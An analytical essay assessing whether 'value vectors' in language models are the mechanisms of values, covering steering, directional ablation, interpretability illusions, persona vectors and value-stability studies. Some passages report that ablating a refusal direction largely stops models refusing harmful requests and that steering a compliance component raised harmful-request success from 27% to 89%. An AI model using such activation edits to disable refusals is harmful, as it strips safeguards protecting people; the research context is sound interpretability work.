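Han and colleagues describe their value vectors as "feature directions representing value mechanisms". Their steering results support a weaker claim, that adding a vector makes the model express the value more. Caffeine makes people more alert too, but it isn't how someone who never drinks coffee wakes up in the morning. To get from "adding v makes the model express security" to "v is how the model represents security and acts on it", one needs several more claims, and each has its own test:

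| Claim about v | Test | Evidence for value vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The value can be read from it | Project new texts onto v | Weak but positive for moral foundations |
| Adding it is sufficient | Steering | Plentiful |
| The model needs it | Remove it from unsteered runs | Apparently none |
| It does little else | Measure abilities, refusals and other values | Partial |
| No other direction works as well | Compare it with other directions | Mostly negative |
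| Ordinary inputs work through it | Track v, or transfer it between runs | Only for character traits |

### Reading the value from the vector

If v represents security, activations should have a larger component along v when a text expresses security. Han and colleagues trained probes that detect value expression very well, but each probe has its own direction. A probe's accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that it can be read from v.

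Yu and colleagues tested their moral-foundation vectors directly by projecting Reddit posts onto them. The vectors separated the posts only weakly, but testing on natural text matters because the invented scenarios used to build the vectors have confounds. Scenarios about loyalty average 14.7 words and those about social norms 11.9, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8, though Yu and colleagues describe the scenarios as similar in length. If the lengths are roughly normal, a random loyalty scenario is longer than a random social-norm one 88% of the time. Yu and colleagues took activations from the last token, where a model may well represent the sentence's length, so the loyalty vector could partly encode length. This might help explain why loyalty was the hardest foundation to detect in the Reddit posts.

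### Removing a direction from a running model

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a sentiment direction is necessary for a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers removed the direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. A model that got 90% of the reviews right would fall to about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%, so the model seems to collect a summary of the sentiment at punctuation marks. Since the researchers added nothing to the activations, the loss of accuracy is evidence that the model uses this direction when it reads ordinary reviews.

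*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects of both adding and ablating a direction. In each of 13 chat models, the researchers computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Han and colleagues cite this work as evidence that complex concepts can have linear directions, but their own evidence for values comes only from adding directions.

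The paper uses the word "ablation" for two other kinds of experiment. In its "vector ablations", the overlap between the intrinsic and prompted vectors is subtracted, and what is left is used for steering. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the intrinsic vector is (1, 0) and the prompted remainder is (0, 0.8). Steering with the remainder gives (2, 1.8), which leaves the component along the intrinsic vector unchanged. Ablating the intrinsic vector would remove that component and give (0, 1). Only this removal tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the intrinsic vector. The "ablation experiments" in the appendix compare vectors from different tokens and from probes, again by adding them.

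Yu and colleagues also subtract their vectors, which lowers the questionnaire scores. But subtraction is still steering, so subtracting a direction the model never uses could lower a score, just as adding it could raise one. Neither team reports a directional ablation among its steering experiments.

Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could collect dilemmas in which one option is safer, record how often the unsteered model recommends that option, and repeat the test with the component along the security vector held constant:

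a → a − (a·u − m)u

Here u is the security vector rescaled to length 1, and m is the average component along it in ordinary text. Using m instead of zero avoids pushing activations outside their normal range. If recommendations of the safer option fell from 70% to 50%, and removing random directions or the other nine value vectors left them near 70%, this would be good evidence that the model uses the security vector. A null result would be harder to interpret, because later layers might recover the value from the rest of the activation.

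### A pathway that the model doesn't normally use

Even a successful ablation can mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe an "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention has the right effect by way of a pathway that is normally dormant. A network with three hidden units is enough to show how this happens. Let x be how strongly a prompt calls for security, let y be how strongly the reply recommends the safe option, and let

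h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

On ordinary inputs, y equals x, and all of the information reaches y through the third unit. The first unit also contains x but has no connection to y. The second unit is strongly connected to y but is always 0.

Now consider the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third unit. Its dot product with h is x, so a probe along this direction would read the prompt perfectly. For x = 4, interventions along it have these effects:

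| Intervention | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Add (1, 1, 0) | (5, 1, 4) | 6 |
| Ablate (1, 1, 0) | (2, −2, 4) | 0 |

The direction passes the reading, addition and removal tests, although the network never uses it to get from x to y. Removal works only because it pushes the second unit to −2, a value that no prompt produces. Testing the two parts of the direction separately shows that adding (1, 0, 0) has no effect on y and that the component along (0, 1, 0) contains no information about x. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found similar cases in real language models, including on a factual recall task.

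In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition. They argue that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions. If the reply is right, a direction that looks suspicious when split into components is not necessarily spurious. But the example still shows that the right effect on the output isn't enough to establish how that effect was produced.

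A difference in means is safer in this respect than a direction found by optimisation. In the example, the mean of h over prompts with x = 4 minus the mean over prompts with x = 0 is (4, 0, 4). It has no component along the dormant unit, because that unit is the same in both sets. Gradient descent on y would give the dormant unit twice the weight of the unit the network uses. This may partly explain why the output-based vectors of Abootorabi and colleagues steer the model without reproducing the value circle.

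A difference in means can still activate an unused pathway if researchers add too much of it. Suppose a unit in a later layer fires only when the component along v exceeds 3, but that component stays between 0 and 2 in ordinary text. Steering it to 6 would activate a unit that has no role in how the model usually expresses the value. Han and colleagues steer Qwen2.5-7B with four times the distance between their two averages, which could have this effect.

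Yu and colleagues found that scores changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength, which is some evidence against such a threshold. However, their smallest shift was 5% of the typical length of an activation. If activations were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, their component along any one direction would typically be 1/√4096, or about 1.6%, of their length. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the comparison is rough, but even the weakest steering may have gone beyond the natural range. Comparing each shift with the projections of the Reddit posts would show how far it goes beyond what natural text produces.

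### What else the vector changes

A vector that made a model more cautious, agreeable and long-winded could score well on a test that measures only security. Researchers usually check for side effects with MMLU. Han and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 5 points on it. Yu and colleagues tested 11 of their 14 models and found losses of at most 2.25 points for shifts of up to 20% of the activation's length. At 40%, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.2 points.

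These losses are small partly because Yu and colleagues add the vector only at the final token of the prompt and read the answer immediately, while Han and colleagues add it at every token. The result for one of the 11 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, is also uninformative, because the model scored 26.45% before steering, where random guessing gives 25%, and so had almost no measured ability to lose.

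Side effects on other values are more informative. Yu and colleagues steered along a vector pointing from authority to care and measured the ten Schwartz values with centred scores, which avoid some problems with the raw PVQ because a general tendency to agree can't raise them. Theory predicts that universalism and benevolence will rise and tradition and conformity will fall. Each prediction held in 10 or 11 of the 14 models.

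The effects were very small, however. In the median model, the strongest steering raised universalism by about 0.02 points. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it raised universalism by 0.07 points and lowered conformity by 0.24. The vector therefore seems to influence related values in the right way, but it barely changes the questionnaire scores.

The results for political ideology don't support the theory. Yu and colleagues write that steering recovers the link between conservatism and the binding foundations, but in their results for individual models, steering towards care made the answer more liberal in four models, more conservative in six, and almost unchanged in the other four. They offer two plausible explanations, that a single question is a noisy measure and that training discourages models from stating political views.

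MMLU also doesn't measure changes in which requests a model will comply with. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with the compliance component that their prompted vectors share, then gave it harmful requests, each combined with nine system prompts that encouraged the model to answer. Steering raised the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded from 27% to 89%. A prompted benevolence vector probably contains some of the same component, so adding it could make a model's advice kinder but also make the model less likely to refuse a request for malware. Testing the value vectors on these requests would show how large the problem is. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't comprehensively measure effects on refusals, bias or toxicity.

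### Many directions with the same effect

The results of Han and colleagues suggest that two different directions can steer a model toward the same value about equally well. On Qwen2.5-7B, the prompted remainders raised the questionnaire score almost as much as the intrinsic vectors did, although the two are at right angles by construction. On the English questionnaire with Llama-3.1-8B at α = 4, the remainders raised the score by 1.75 points and the intrinsic vectors by 1.54. If v were the mechanism for security, one might expect steering along other directions to work much less well. And if a large steering effect made a direction the mechanism for a value, each value would have at least two mechanisms at right angles to each other.

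Yu and colleagues found something similar when they built directions from sparse-autoencoder features, which usually steered more strongly than the original vectors. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Turner described a more extreme case in a 2024 post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*. Each vector made the same small model write code, even though all of them were at right angles to each other.

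Some of this freedom is unavoidable, because steering can't identify a vector uniquely. Suppose that the scores for the ten Schwartz values depend on the activation through ten linear readouts, β₁ to β₁₀. Adding v changes the score for value k by βₖ·v. If n is any vector at right angles to all ten readouts, then

βₖ·(v + n) = βₖ·v + βₖ·n = βₖ·v

so v and v + n have exactly the same effect on all ten scores. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, the possible vectors n fill a space of at least 3,574 dimensions. They can also be of any length. If n is at right angles to v and ten times as long, the cosine between v and v + n is only about 0.1.

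A real model allows fewer alternatives than this, because a very long n would disrupt later layers and ruin the text. Each additional test, such as fluency or performance on unrelated tasks, rules out some of the alternatives, but another questionnaire about the same ten values may rule out very few. The difference in means gives a unique vector only because it is a formula applied to a particular dataset, and a different dataset would give a different vector.

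### Values that need several dimensions

Directions could also be interchangeable because the value occupies more than one dimension. Work by Arditi and colleagues had made refusal seem clearly one-dimensional. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) then used gradient descent to search for refusal directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, and found several independent directions, and even multi-dimensional cones of them, that control whether a model refuses. They also showed that directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent under intervention. So the effects of a prompted remainder and the intrinsic value vector could depend on some of the same later computation, even though the two have a cosine of zero.

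Other concepts can't be reduced to one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) report in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A line can't place every day next to both the day before it and the day after it.

Ablating a single direction can give the wrong answer when a model represents a value with several features. Yu and colleagues found separate care features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Suppose a text about physical suffering has the activation (1, 0) and one about emotional distress has (0, 1). A vector computed from both kinds of text would point along (0.71, 0.71), and removing this direction from (1, 0) would leave (0.5, −0.5). A later layer that reads the first coordinate would still receive half of the original signal. Researchers might then see little change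 in the model's advice about injuries and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its representation of care.

A remedy is to compute a separate vector for each kind of case and remove the subspace the vectors span. For universalism, this would mean at least one vector for tolerance and another for the protection of nature. Removing more dimensions also does more general damage to the model, so the right comparison is with removing a random subspace of the same size.

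### Do ordinary inputs act through the vector?

The most relevant evidence on natural use comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025). Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three character traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make up facts. They then tested whether the component of the models' activations along each vector changed when they altered the models' behaviour by other means.

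In the experiment on prompts, the researchers gave the models system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They measured the activation's component along the trait vector at the last token before the answer, and another model scored the answer for the trait. The component and the score correlated at 0.75 to 0.83. The researchers measured the component before the model had written anything, so the vectors predicted the behaviour rather than just describing text already written. However, much of the correlation comes from large differences between kinds of prompt, so the vectors are less useful for predicting differences between similar prompts.

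The fine-tuning experiment measured how far training on various datasets moved a model's average activation along each vector. The size of this shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the trained model showed the trait. This is better evidence of natural use, since the trained model shows the trait without being prompted to. Subtracting a trait's vector also weakened the trait in models that had acquired it in training. But the shift along one trait's vector also correlated at 0.34 to 0.86 with how strongly the model showed a different trait, so the vectors seem to track a general change in character as well as a specific one.

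No study of Schwartz values seems to have repeated either experiment. The fine-tuning experiment would be especially useful because the training data could show the value in choices without naming it. Researchers could train a model on travel bookings in which it always pays extra for the refundable fare, then ask it about savings, health and home repairs. If its activations moved further along the security vector than along the other nine, and its advice became more cautious, that would suggest the vector represents something broader than talk about safety. If the advice changed but the activations hardly moved along the vector, the new advice would depend on something else.

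A correlation still wouldn't show that the effect passes through v. To test this, researchers could transfer only the component along v from one run to another. Let a be the activation at the last token of a user's message without a value prompt, and a′ the activation at the same token with one. The transfer is

a → a + [(a′ − a)·u]u

where u is again v rescaled to length 1. Suppose the model recommends the safer option 30% of the time without the value prompt and 80% of the time with it. If the transfer raises the rate from 30% to 45%, it reproduces 15 of the 50 points, or 30% of the effect. Unlike ordinary steering, this method has no strength to choose, because the prompt itself determines the size of the shift. A dormant pathway could still distort the result, but a difference in means at least reduces that risk.

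### Is there a stable value to find?

All of these tests assume that the model has something stable to represent. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with people's on how they rank values and how those values correlate. The match depended on the prompt and was closest under "value anchoring", where the prompt tells the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value.

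This result suggests that models encode which values go together and can produce answers consistent with a value profile once a prompt sets one. A set of anchored prompts resembles a population of different people, which is what the human correlations describe. The result doesn't show that a model has a profile of its own without such a prompt.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude more confidently that models do have values, which they define as a "latent and stable preference structure" that a model's judgements reflect across contexts. They gave 106 models 150,000 queries each, spread over 625 scenarios. They then converted the answers into scores for the ten Schwartz values and compared them with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey.

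Zhang and colleagues base part of their argument on the combination of "swing", where a model's answers change between runs, and "rigidity", where they keep returning to the same stance. They show both with a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict which emoji goes with a tweet. Over half of the tweets received inconsistent answers across five runs, even at low-randomness settings. But the share of runs that gave a model's most common answer exceeded its accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, which they take as a sign of a stable internal preference.

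The gap between consistency and accuracy is poor evidence of values, because any biased guesser shows the same gap. A program that always predicts a red heart would be perfectly consistent and usually wrong, but nobody would say it has values.

The survey comparison is more relevant. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between different groups' score distributions. The largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences between the averages, and most models' answers clustered in a small region. This is good evidence that models have typical answers that persist across many repetitions.

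Some of the distance could come from how models use the answer scale. Zhang and colleagues found five groups among the human respondents, one of which has low scores on all ten values. The researchers can't have centred each person's scores, because a low score on some values would then require a high score on others. Models that tend to give high ratings could therefore appear far from every country without having unusual priorities.

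Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models had less variance than any national group, and describe these models as more ordered than any human population. But the variance within a country is mostly variance between people. One Norwegian who answered the same questions 240 times would presumably give less varied answers than a group of Norwegians would. Judging whether a model is unusually stable would require comparing it with individuals who answer repeatedly.

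How much stability is necessary depends on what it means for a model to have a value. On one view, it means only that the model expresses the value consistently. People attribute values to each other because of what they say and do, and a chatbot acts only by writing. If a chatbot recommends the safer option in nearly every conversation, saying that it doesn't really value security adds no further prediction. On this view, researchers could call v the mechanism of the value once they had shown that the model's usual expression of security depends on v.

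A stricter view, closer to Schwartz's definition, is that a model holds a value only if its choices are consistent with that value across contexts, including ones where nobody mentions the value and where acting on it means giving something up. A model might praise caution in conversation, then book the cheapest non-refundable ticket when it works as a travel agent. Its conversations would be evidence that it values security under the looser view, but the booking would be evidence against this under the stricter one. Under the stricter view, a vector that raised the model's PVQ score without changing its bookings would be a mechanism for talking about security, not for valuing it.

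For models that take actions, the stricter view seems more useful, because what they say may not reliably predict what they do. But it shouldn't require perfect consistency, since ordinary people would fail that test. Someone who values security may still ride a motorbike, for example. A fair standard would compare a model's consistency with that of people facing the same choices.

A value vector could also be a causal mechanism in a model that has no stable values. Each prompt might set the component along the vector to a different level. Ablating the direction would then reduce the expression of security for every character the model plays, even if none of those characters is the model's default. The booking experiment could help distinguish this case from a stable disposition. If training on refundable fares raised the average component along v by 1.0, and this component varied by only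 0.2 between unrelated conversations, the model would have acquired a fairly stable tendency. If it varied by 3.0, the prompt would usually matter far more than the training.
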